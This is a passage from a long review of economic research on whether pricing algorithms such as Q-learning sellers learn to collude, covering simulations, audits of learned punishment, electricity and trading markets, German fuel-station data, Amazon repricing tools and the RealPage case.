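The algorithms were less able to keep prices high in a variant where an extra seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain fell below 60 per cent, responses to price cuts became mild, and undercutting was profitable in many cases. Random changes in demand had a weaker effect, reducing the profit gain to between 70 and 80 per cent depending on their size.

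The list of available prices also affected the result. With 100 prices instead of 15, the sellers still achieved a gain of 70 per cent. When the team extended the list down to just below cost, the gain was lower than in the baseline but still above 60 per cent. Since the sellers never settled on the added prices, the result depends partly on what they tried while learning.

### How long it takes

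Sessions lasted from about 400,000 periods with little exploration to several million with a great deal. The average at the midpoint of the team's settings was 850,000 periods, or about eight years of trading if each period lasts five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* concludes from such figures that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but they point out that profits start to rise well before a session finishes and that a firm could first train its program in a simulated market. A session takes only a few seconds of computing time.

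But a program trained against one rival may be of little use against another. When the team paired sellers from different sessions and turned off random exploration, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken. Each pair had evidently learned its own arrangement, which a newcomer had to learn. In Go, by contrast, most of what a program learns in self-play is useful against any opponent.

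### Other rules and other algorithms

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. All customers buy the cheaper product, and each seller chooses its price knowing only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, each seller's Q-table has only 49 entries, one for each combination of the rival's price and its own.

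After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein defines as a collusive equilibrium, in which both sellers earn more than in a competitive benchmark and neither can do better given the other's rule. In 241 of these runs, the sellers charged the price that maximised their joint profit. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled downwards, then jumped back to the old level within a few periods. The seller that had cut its price lost more from the spiral than it gained from the cut.

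The outcome changed when Klein increased the number of available prices to 25. The sellers gradually undercut each other until one raised its price sharply, and then the decline began again. The same seller always raised its price first, at a cost to itself, while the other benefited. Average profits were still above the benchmark, but almost none of these runs were in equilibrium. In the journal version, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Klein therefore says that sellers can learn collusive equilibria when the set of prices is limited.

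In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) reproduced the original experiment by translating its program from Fortran into Python, and again obtained profit gains of 70 to 90 per cent and a price war after a forced price cut. This makes a programming error in the original an unlikely explanation. The translation keeps the same kind of learner and the same market, so it can't show whether the result holds for other learners or in more realistic markets.

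Frick kept the same market but gave each seller two neural networks, one that estimates the long-run value of a price and another that chooses what to charge. A Q-learning seller treats 1.62 and 1.66 as unrelated options, whereas a network that learns about one price also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices. Frick's sellers can charge any price in the range, and they explore more in situations where they have learned less.

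These sellers trained for 50,000 periods, which would take just under six years if they changed prices every hour. Q-learning needed about a million periods, or 114 years at the same rate. Frick then forced each seller to cut its price to the level that earned the most in the short run. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests. In the other tests, it usually gained the seller only a few hundredths of a per cent.

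So collusion can emerge much faster than with Q-learning, but less reliably and at lower prices. The profit gain averaged about 30 per cent over 100 runs, with a range of 10 to 60, whereas sellers choosing prices at random would have achieved 40 per cent. A seller can also pass the test without having learned to collude, because at competitive prices a further cut loses money whether or not the rival retaliates. The pass rate was already 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level.

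A different neural-network method raised the profit gain above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods. Judged only by their profits, these sellers would have seemed the most successful colluders of all, but Frick found that they charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a rival could have undercut them without any response.

### Who had foreseen it

Waltman and Kaymak had observed something similar twelve years before Calvano and colleagues published their results. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The firms generally learned to restrict output, though less than a monopolist would, and this kept the price up.

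Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but it appeared even where the firms had no means of punishing one another. Calvano and colleagues point out that short-sighted firms with no memory restricted output even more than the others did. Such firms have no strategic reason to restrict output, so some of the high prices probably came from poor learning. Waltman and Kaymak had therefore already found high prices in 2008, but not the response to undercutting that Calvano and colleagues present as new.

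The legal argument came later. Ezrachi and Stucke (2020), in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, defend a warning they had been giving since 2016, when another legal scholar, Mehra, also raised it. Klein summarises the warning in two parts. First, algorithms can watch competitors' prices and retaliate faster than people, which makes collusion easier to maintain. Second, if algorithms learn to collude on their own, without any agreement between firms, current competition law does not forbid it.

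In 2015, the economist Salcedo made an even stronger prediction, arguing that well-designed pricing algorithms would inevitably end up colluding. The proof assumes that each algorithm can periodically read its rival's program while that program stays fixed, which the simulated sellers can't do.

Other economists, including Kühn and Tadelis in 2017 and Schwalbe soon afterwards, accepted that algorithms might help to stabilise collusion but doubted that they could start it. Many high prices are possible, so firms have to coordinate on one of them and on a way of enforcing it. These critics took experiments with people as evidence that such coordination realistically requires communication, which would be illegal. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that automated systems reaching a meeting of minds was "still science fiction", though she wanted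 regulators to be ready for it. According to Ezrachi and Stucke, some economists called algorithmic tacit collusion "unlikely, if not impossible".

The debate continued after the first simulations circulated. *Algorithmic Collusion A Real Problem for Competition Policy* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a survey for competition lawyers, cites a then-new paper by Schrepel whose title refers to the "fundamental unimportance" of algorithmic collusion for antitrust law.

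The simulations only partly answer the critics' objection. The sellers coordinated without communicating and without converging on an obvious price, since different pairs settled at different levels. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods in a market that hardly changed, and they lost most of the benefit when they met a new rival. Critics could still be right that firms could not realistically coordinate this way.

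The main result was therefore uncertain beforehand rather than unexpected. Calvano and colleagues were looking for collusion, and they had Waltman and Kaymak's earlier experiment to start from. They did not know what they would find, because the mathematics of several Q-learning sellers adapting to one another was too difficult to solve and economists disagreed about the answer. But anyone following the debate over pricing algorithms in 2018 could have named both possible answers before the experiment ran. Some details do seem to have been unpredicted, such as the small rise in profits among the least patient sellers.

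## Whether the pricing algorithms learned to collude

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war that follows a forced price cut as punishment. If they are right, a better program would not profit from cutting its price, so improving the software won't help customers. If the programs have instead failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable, better programs will learn to make it and prices will fall.

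### Too little exploration

Suppose two Q-learning sellers happen to be charging a high price when random exploration fades out. Each seller's estimate of what undercutting would earn may date from when its rival was pricing almost at random, and may be too low. A seller that doesn't try the lower price won't correct its estimate, so the price can stay high even if the rival wouldn't punish a cut.

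Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated battery operators that buy and sell a storable good. The programs knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin found that this could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication, and that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the programs were learning. *Learning to Charge More* adds a proof that covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and a minimum probability that they do.

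Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) report in *Algorithmic Collusion* that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They call such cases spurious, but maintain that the programs in their 2020 experiment learned genuine collusion.

If too little exploration causes high prices, more exploration should lower them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. But frequent random prices would also disrupt a punishment scheme by setting off repeated price wars, so this result fits both explanations. In the 2020 experiment, however, groups of three sellers earned more when their settings allowed more exploration.

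### Estimates that move together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a mechanism that works even if the sellers have no memory of past prices. In one example, two firms with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and it goes to the cheaper firm or is split equally if the prices match. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If they differ, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a firm therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever the other firm charges.

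Each seller keeps one estimate per price and updates only the estimate for the price it just charged. The table shows an example with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profit. Both sellers start with estimates of 1.00 for the high price and 0.98 for the low one, and seller A tries the low price at random in period 1.

| Period | A charges | B charges | A's new estimates for 2 and 0.5 | B's new estimates for 2 and 0.5 |
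|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 and 1.007 | 0.90 and 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 and 0.969 | 0.90 and 0.945 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.969 | 0.90 and 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.934 | 0.90 and 0.940 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.903 | 0.90 and 0.909 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.876 | 0.90 and 0.880 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 and 0.876 | 0.91 and 0.880 |

While both sellers charge 0.5, their estimates for that price fall towards 0.625. Their estimates for a price of 2 stay at 0.90 because neither is charging it. In period 7 both return to 2 and each earns 1 again. Because they return together, neither is undercut for long enough to abandon that price. An observer would see a price cut, a few periods of low prices and a recovery, but the low prices can't be punishment because the sellers can't remember the cut.

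Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on sellers learning slowly about prices they rarely charge. Suppose each seller also worked out what the price it didn't charge would have earned against the rival's actual price. Its estimate for 2 would then fall by a tenth in every period in which the rival charged 0.5, and would never overtake the estimate for 0.5 again. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) had simulated sellers with 100 possible prices and found that, when sellers gave no weight to future profit, updating every price led to competitive pricing but updating only the price charged did not.

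More exploration also breaks the coupling, but it may take a great deal. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's games, two players can each put two dollars into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. In a simplified version of the model where both players start with the same estimates, they are sure to learn this only if they act at random at least this often:

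1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 this is about 67 per cent of the time, whereas researchers normally use 10 per cent or less.

Other studies also find high prices where sellers cannot punish each other for undercutting. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan simulated programs that could not observe their rivals' actions but still often learned what looked like collusion in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed in 2021 that two identical programs without any randomness experiment in step, so neither gets data on what it would gain by undercutting alone.

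However, coupling between sellers without memory can't explain most of what Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020. When they removed their sellers' memory, profits fell almost to the competitive level.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without punishment or faulty learning. In their basic market, a single customer buys from the cheaper of two sellers, production costs nothing and the highest possible price is 1. Competition would drive the price almost to zero.

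One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single fixed price against the same rival prices. The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the random seller draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, which earns it 0.125 on average. The customer pays 0.375 on average.

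The random seller would not gain for long by always charging 0.49, because the learner would soon learn to undercut it at 0.48. It earns more by sometimes charging a high price, which gives the learner a reason to keep its own price up. With the best possible distribution of prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that each seller earns about 0.37 and the customer pays about 0.74. If the learner also meets a stricter no-regret condition, the two algorithms are in equilibrium. Neither seller can then gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm, even though the random seller never adjusts its strategy.

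The learner follows a price down because doing so is profitable at the time, and it would do the same against any rival. This is true even if its readiness to follow deters undercutting much as a threat would.

This result matters for how collusion is defined and for regulation, but it does not explain the 2020 experiment, in which both sellers learned and could react. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal to require algorithms that provably reach competitive prices when all sellers use them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this requirement protects customers only if every seller complies. If only one of two sellers complies, the other has a strong incentive to use a pricing rule that raises the price, and both profit.

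### An audit of the punishment

The sellers in the original experiment may still have learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this directly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They rebuilt the same market, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million periods each, and then switched off learning and exploration. On average, prices ended about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, much as they had in 2020.

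The price war also reappeared. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

The researchers then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival. In 960 pairs, the rival still dropped its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, before both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction in this market. It is not obvious why a rule meant to stop undercutting would produce this response.

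To test whether each seller had learned a strategy it could use against new opponents, the team turned learning off and made 2,000 random matches between sellers from separate training runs. The collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched their sellers, but had let them keep learning and recover. Turning learning off meant the test measured only what each seller had learned in its original training.

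Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle, which is why prices returned to it after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance.

Trained sellers returned to their old prices in 99 per cent of trials. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same figure, 92 per cent of sessions, as evidence for their interpretation. But sellers given random tables also returned to their old prices in 70 per cent of trials. Trained sellers did return faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14.

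In another test, sellers faced a scripted opponent that charged a high price until a seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever after. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it and lost the high price. The table format did not cause this, since the researchers could write a working punishment rule into a table of the same size.

Finally, they calculated the most profitable reply to each frozen seller. A one-period price cut followed by a return to the old rule lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, which confirms the original result. But a seller can also keep adjusting its price during the price war, and the best plan of this kind raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both sellers were already playing their best reply in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion lasts because the sellers never try deviating, rather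 than because deviating would be unprofitable.

### The case for calling it collusion

The finding about price rises is weaker than it looks, because in theory a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the agreed price, even an upward one, and still be part of an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge this, although no documented human cartel has punished a member for pricing above the agreed level.

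Their account also explains the return of prices better than the fall. Sellers picking at random from the 15 prices would go below 1.78 about 60 per cent of the time, but rivals lowered their price after a cut in 99 per cent of pairs. Something in training therefore made a lower price the usual response.

Those who see collusion can also cite the 2020 finding that sellers earned far less when their discount factor, the weight they give to future profits, was much lower. This is what one would expect if threats kept prices up. It is not obvious why the discount factor should matter if prices only drift back to a resting point. The audit used only one discount factor, so it does not address this evidence.

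Training length also affects how profitable it is to deviate. When the researchers retrained five pairs until their rules stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best reply fell from 17.5 to 10.4 per cent. The other findings held, but five pairs is a very small sample.

The audit also doesn't cover the results from newer algorithms. Frick treats high prices as mutual best responses wherever a one-period price cut was unprofitable. The audit shows why that test is insufficient, but it doesn't show that Frick's sellers would fail a stricter one.

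The evidence best supports the view that Q-learning sellers learn responses that make a simple price cut unprofitable but don't protect the high price against a rival that plans several steps ahead. Whether this counts as collusion depends on which deviations one expects a rival to try. A firm would need to know its competitor's pricing rule, or experiment at some cost, to find the plan that gains 17.5 per cent.

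### Different programs and different timing

Whether firms would use such programs may matter more to competition authorities than how the high prices arise. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubt that firms would. They object that the programs take a long time to learn and that the simulated competitors must all use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and have the same settings and price lists. They argue that this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), they also found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning.

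They conclude that authorities have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to run a cartel or write collusive intent into the code. They leave open whether other algorithms could become a threat.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared table-based Q-learning with two common methods that use neural networks, PPO and DQN. In three kinds of market, the neural-network sellers generally settled closer to the competitive price than the Q-learning sellers did. They also quickly outperformed Q-learning sellers that had trained in advance, and pairing PPO with DQN made high prices even less likely. However, one of the neural-network methods Frick tried led to very high profits, so the choice of method matters.

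*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulates two Q-learning sellers that revise their prices at random moments. When one revises its price, the other does so at the same moment with some fixed probability. The simulations suggest that random timing can reduce collusion, but that sellers are more likely to collude if they can detect and react to a rival's current price change.

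If collusive programs do badly against others, profit-seeking firms should avoid them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, tested this by letting firms choose their programs. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers and sorted the sellers into three groups: those that had colluded little with their training partner, those that had colluded but that a well-informed rival could exploit, and those that had colluded and were harder to exploit. Each firm chose a group, or a random starting table, and how fast its program would keep learning. The program then competed against one from a different training run for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

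When the firms had equal costs, collusion could be a rational choice. In one equilibrium, both firms chose fast-learning programs that colluded but could be exploited, and the profit gain was about 70 per cent. In another, the firms mixed several programs and the gain was about 50 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for sellers that had trained together. High prices therefore need not depend on partners that trained together, and Den Boer and colleagues' objection is too strong in that respect. However, both firms still chose from the same collection of Q-learning programs.

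Small changes reduced the collusion. When both firms' costs fell from 1 to 0.8, undercutting became more attractive and prices became less collusive. When only one firm's cost fell, that firm mostly chose programs that had colluded little, and collusion no longer lasted. In the 2020 experiments, collusion had survived much larger cost differences, but those sellers had trained together and could not choose their programs. Collusion also weakened in shorter games and when programs began with pessimistic estimates.

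Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their trained pairs, meaning threats that would have been rational to carry out. This agrees with the audit. Yet some of their sellers still earned high profits against a rival playing its best reply, so a learned rule can sometimes reward cooperation from a partner it was not trained with.

### Trading and electricity

Punishment and faulty learning can also produce the same result in different conditions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated financial markets in which trading programs use reinforcement learning. The programs earned more than competition would allow, in two ways. In the first, reported as "artificial intelligence" in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other*, they learn to respond to price movements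 in a way that deters aggressive trading. In the second, reported as "artificial stupidity", a shared learning bias leads them all to abandon aggressive strategies after bad results.

In electricity markets, full power lines are another possible cause of high prices, because a generator may be the only one able to supply its area. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators on a small network. Each learned how far to bid above its cost from its own results and the prices across the network, without seeing its rivals' bids. The generators trained in 18 versions of the market, with and without limits on the power lines, and their mark-ups were much larger with the limits.

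They chose three cases that looked suspicious and tested each in three ways:

- They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit, and watched whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
- They retrained the generators with little memory and almost no weight on future profit.
- They had the generators take turns choosing their most profitable bid, to see whether an early gain gave way to lower profits for all.

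The researchers judged that two cases, both with low demand, passed all three tests. The third case passed none, and they attributed its high prices to the network.

The second test is less clear than that verdict suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected short-sighted generators to bid more competitively, but bids did not consistently fall. They still counted the result as evidence of collusion in the two cases because the generators no longer responded to a forced deviation. This change is good reason to think the earlier response depended on memory or patience. But high bids could persist without that response, so punishment was not necessary to sustain them. The researchers accept that limited power lines helped keep prices high even in these two cases.

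### Telling the explanations apart

Because a price war followed by a recovery is compatible with several explanations, the useful tests are those in which the explanations disagree.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | No way of undercutting pays, and impatient sellers charge less | Single cuts rarely pay, but longer plans usually do. Much less patient sellers earned less in 2020 |
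| Too little exploration | Sellers cut prices once they have tried enough alternatives | Mixed, and more exploration sometimes raised profits |
| Coupled estimates | High prices need no memory, and disappear if sellers update every price | Confirmed in simple markets, but sellers without memory priced almost competitively in the 2020 market |
| A seller that never reacts | Prices stay high beside a fixed random pricing rule | Proved for no-regret learners |
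| A resting point specific to the pair | Any disturbance ends at the old price, and new partners lose the high price | Confirmed for Q-learning sellers with learning off |

The last explanation covers only where a trained pair ends up, so it can be true alongside explanations of how the pair got there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves suggest that coupled estimates may bring a pair to its high price, which persists once exploration stops.

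A follow-up experiment could repeat the audit at several discount factors. It would support punishment if the best plan for undercutting gained least in the pairs with the highest prices, and count against it if gains and prices were unrelated. Re-matching and forced price rises could also be used to test neural-network sellers, for which the published evidence of punishment still comes mainly from one-period price cuts.

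## Pricing software in real markets

Calvano and colleagues could read every entry in their simulated sellers' pricing tables. Real firms and their software vendors keep such details secret, so economists usually see only the prices. Software can raise prices in three ways. Programs that competitors run independently may learn to avoid undercutting one another. A person may write a fixed rule that leads rivals to raise their prices. Or competitors may get their prices from the same vendor, which can use confidential data from all of them. Only the first would be a strategy that nobody wrote into the software, and it is also the hardest to identify from prices alone.

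### Fuel stations in Germany

Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a government agency within a minute, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. The government introduced the rule to increase competition, but the rule also lets a station's software detect a rival's price cut almost at once. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the reports from 16,027 stations between 2016 and 2018 in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of what happens when pricing software spreads through a whole market.

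Trade publications indicated that software using machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody disclosed which stations had bought it. The team therefore looked for sudden changes in each station's number of price changes per day, their average size and how quickly the station reacted to a rival. For each measure, the team used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. It counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was supposed to have arrived.

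Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), later summarised a revised analysis in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They describe four measures, including reactions to crude oil prices and local weather, and put adoption at about 20 per cent, so a third of the original adopters may have been doubtful cases.

Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so a simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. A capable manager, for example, might buy the software and also raise the station's margin by other means. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margin. The variable was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand can encourage adoption with training and subsidies but doesn't base that decision on the circumstances of one station. The subsidies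 may cover only part of the cost, which helps explain why stations of the same brand adopt at different times. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in the United States in 1997, for instance, station owners paid up to $17,000 for each new pump and received a rebate of $1,000.

The method would fail if brands that favoured the software also changed their pricing in some other way at the same time. As a check, the team used local broadband quality instead, since most of the software runs over the internet. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

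The 2021 version reports these changes in margin, the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price. A market is a postcode area.

| Station or market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor | No significant change |
| Adopter with competitors | Up 0.9 cents per litre |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

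Average margins did not change at stations without competitors, and their highest prices fell. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs should have helped these stations too, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition.

The size of the effect is less certain. Clark and Ershov put the average increase for all adopters at about 15 per cent, up from 9 per cent in the 2021 version. They put the increase at almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. The figure for those markets is 30 per cent in Ershov's talk on the study, announced as MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). However, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still find in the journal article that margins rise only for stations with competitors, and that in markets of two or three stations they rise only if all the stations adopt.

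### The year before margins rose

In markets where both stations adopted pricing software, margins started to rise only about a year later. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the software took to learn. Simulated sellers also need a long time to reach stable high prices, whereas software programmed to charge more should have raised margins immediately.

The stations' behaviour also changed around the time margins rose. A station became more likely to follow its rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The station with the higher price became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The team concludes that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

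Assad and colleagues don't know which algorithms the stations were running. A trade magazine had reported that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, was available in Germany, but a2i told them that it had never been active there. The company's published description of its software doesn't mention deliberate experiments with prices, and they think the software resembles passive learning, in which a program adapts to how rivals have responded in the past. They cite a 1990 result that such a program can't reach a collusive equilibrium if it also maximises only its immediate profit. But a2i's description implies that its program plans ahead, so the result may not apply to it. Other vendors disclose even less about their software.

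The team also can't tell whether the two stations in a market used the same software. Kalibrate, another vendor, has had contracts with at least two German fuel brands. If competitors bought from the same vendor, the higher margins might come from how that vendor designed its software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out.

The delay could therefore have other explanations, such as a vendor updating its product during the year or station managers ceasing to override its suggestions. The German data are good evidence that software weakened competition, but only suggestive evidence that it learned to do so.

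*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) fills one of these gaps with Swedish data that show which algorithm each station used and when. Between 2021 and 2023, only a handful of stations used AI. They changed prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Fixed rules were far more common, and three of the four major chains bought them from outside companies.

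Sweden has too few AI stations to provide much evidence on markets where all competitors use AI, which is where German margins rose most. Friberg also found that, in markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Most of the Swedish algorithms followed fixed rules, so a fast response to a price cut is not in itself a sign of learning.

### Rules that raise prices without learning

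Many sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which change a product's price automatically when competitors change theirs. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using such a tool, and that market prices fell by almost 10 per cent. This is what one would expect if each tool is set to undercut the others.

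The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get competitors to follow. Musolff found that competitors do raise their prices in response.

In a made-up example, two sellers' programs take turns undercutting each other, so the price falls by one cent every five minutes until it reaches a floor of $10. One seller then adds a rule that returns its price to $15 at midnight. The other program is set to stay a cent below its rival, so it jumps to $14.99 and the decline begins again. By the next midnight, the price has fallen only to about $12.12, and the day's average is about $13.56. Neither program has learned anything or punished the other. A person wrote the reset, so it is not an emergent strategy, even if a chart of the prices might look much like the cycles in the simulations.

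Vendors of pricing tools for Amazon sellers advertise that their products avoid price wars and "look to raise prices 24/7", according to The Sling, a website on competition policy. The Sling also notes that sellers can get only limited information about competitors through Amazon's interface, so the tools involve no obvious exchange of confidential data.

Simple rules can also raise prices when one seller is merely faster than another. Brown and MacKay developed a model in which firms choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices, and showed that prices can rise without collusion. The effect of speed appears in a smaller example with invented numbers. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

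12 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price)

units. A seller's most profitable reply to a rival's price r is 2 + r/3. If both set prices at the same time, both charge 3. Now suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other reprices every hour. The slow seller knows that if it charges more, the fast one will soon find it profitable to charge more too.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
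|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both price at the same time | 3.00 | 3.00 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| One reprices faster | 3.43 | 3.14 | 27.4 | 29.6 |

Both sellers charge and earn more, though their prices are still well below the 6 that would maximise joint profit. The fast seller just charges whatever is most profitable at the moment, which makes the slow seller price less aggressively without any threat.

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that this is in some respects a more serious threat to customers than collusion. One firm with a superior algorithm can start it alone, and it can affect most markets where firms price by algorithm, whereas collusion needs more specific conditions. It doesn't naturally explain the German results, though, because unequal speed should matter most when only one of two stations has the software, and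 margins didn't change in those markets.

Algorithmic pricing does not always mean higher prices for customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that algorithm use was associated with relatively lower prices where customers found it harder to search for products.

### People against self-taught sellers

People also keep prices high through tacit collusion. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares people with Q-learning programs in the same laboratory market. Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and each firm chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each of 60 simulated customers buys one unit from the cheapest firm and will pay up to 4. After every round, there is a 95 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average.

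The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. With two firms, each earns 120 per round if both charge 4, but only 30 if both charge 1. A firm that cuts its price to 3 while the other still charges 4 takes the whole market and earns 180. Undercutting is more tempting with three firms, because each earns only 80 when all charge 4.

The programs learned in simulations beforehand and then kept a fixed strategy while they played against people.

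| Market | Prices compared with a market of people only |
|---|---|
| Two firms, one program | Similar |
| Two firms, both programs | Higher |
| Three firms, one program | Lower |
| Three firms, mostly programs | Can be higher, especially if the people are inexperienced |

The results for two firms resemble those for German duopolies, where margins rose only if both stations adopted pricing software. In Werner's market, though, the kind of program setting the prices is known.

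The market is also simple enough for Werner to interpret what the programs learned. The most successful ones used "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy for the prisoner's dilemma in which a player repeats its last choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two such players both charge a high price and one undercuts the other, the undercutter does well and keeps its low price, while its rival does badly and switches to a low price. Both then do badly, so they return to the high price after one round of low prices.

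People used many different strategies against the programs, and outcomes in mixed markets varied greatly. A program's effect also seems to depend on its strategy. Werner cites an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which one of three firms used tit-for-tat, a researcher-written rule that copies the rival's previous move. That program made the market more collusive than one with three people, whereas one of Werner's self-taught programs made the market more competitive. Whether people knew they were playing against a computer made no difference in Normann and Sternberg's experiment.

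It is uncertain how often real firms use self-taught pricing programs. Werner cites a survey of third-party pricing tools for online sellers, in which 27 per cent of providers claimed to offer self-learning algorithms. In total, 56 per cent claimed some form of AI, and the rest used simpler methods such as fixed rules. The providers were describing their own products, and they have a commercial reason to call them intelligent. In one better-documented case, researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning that did better than the company's previous methods.

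### Competitors with the same vendor

In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large landlords. It alleged that RealPage gathered private data from competing landlords and used the data to recommend rents to each of them. According to the complaint, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by 25 per cent within a year (McGlinchy, 2026, *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*). Like the other best-known lawsuits over pricing software, this one does not concern self-taught programs or resets.

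Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub and its customers are the spokes, who may coordinate through it without speaking to one another. This doesn't require a learning algorithm, since a clerk with a telephone could play the same role if the competitors supplied the data and followed the advice.

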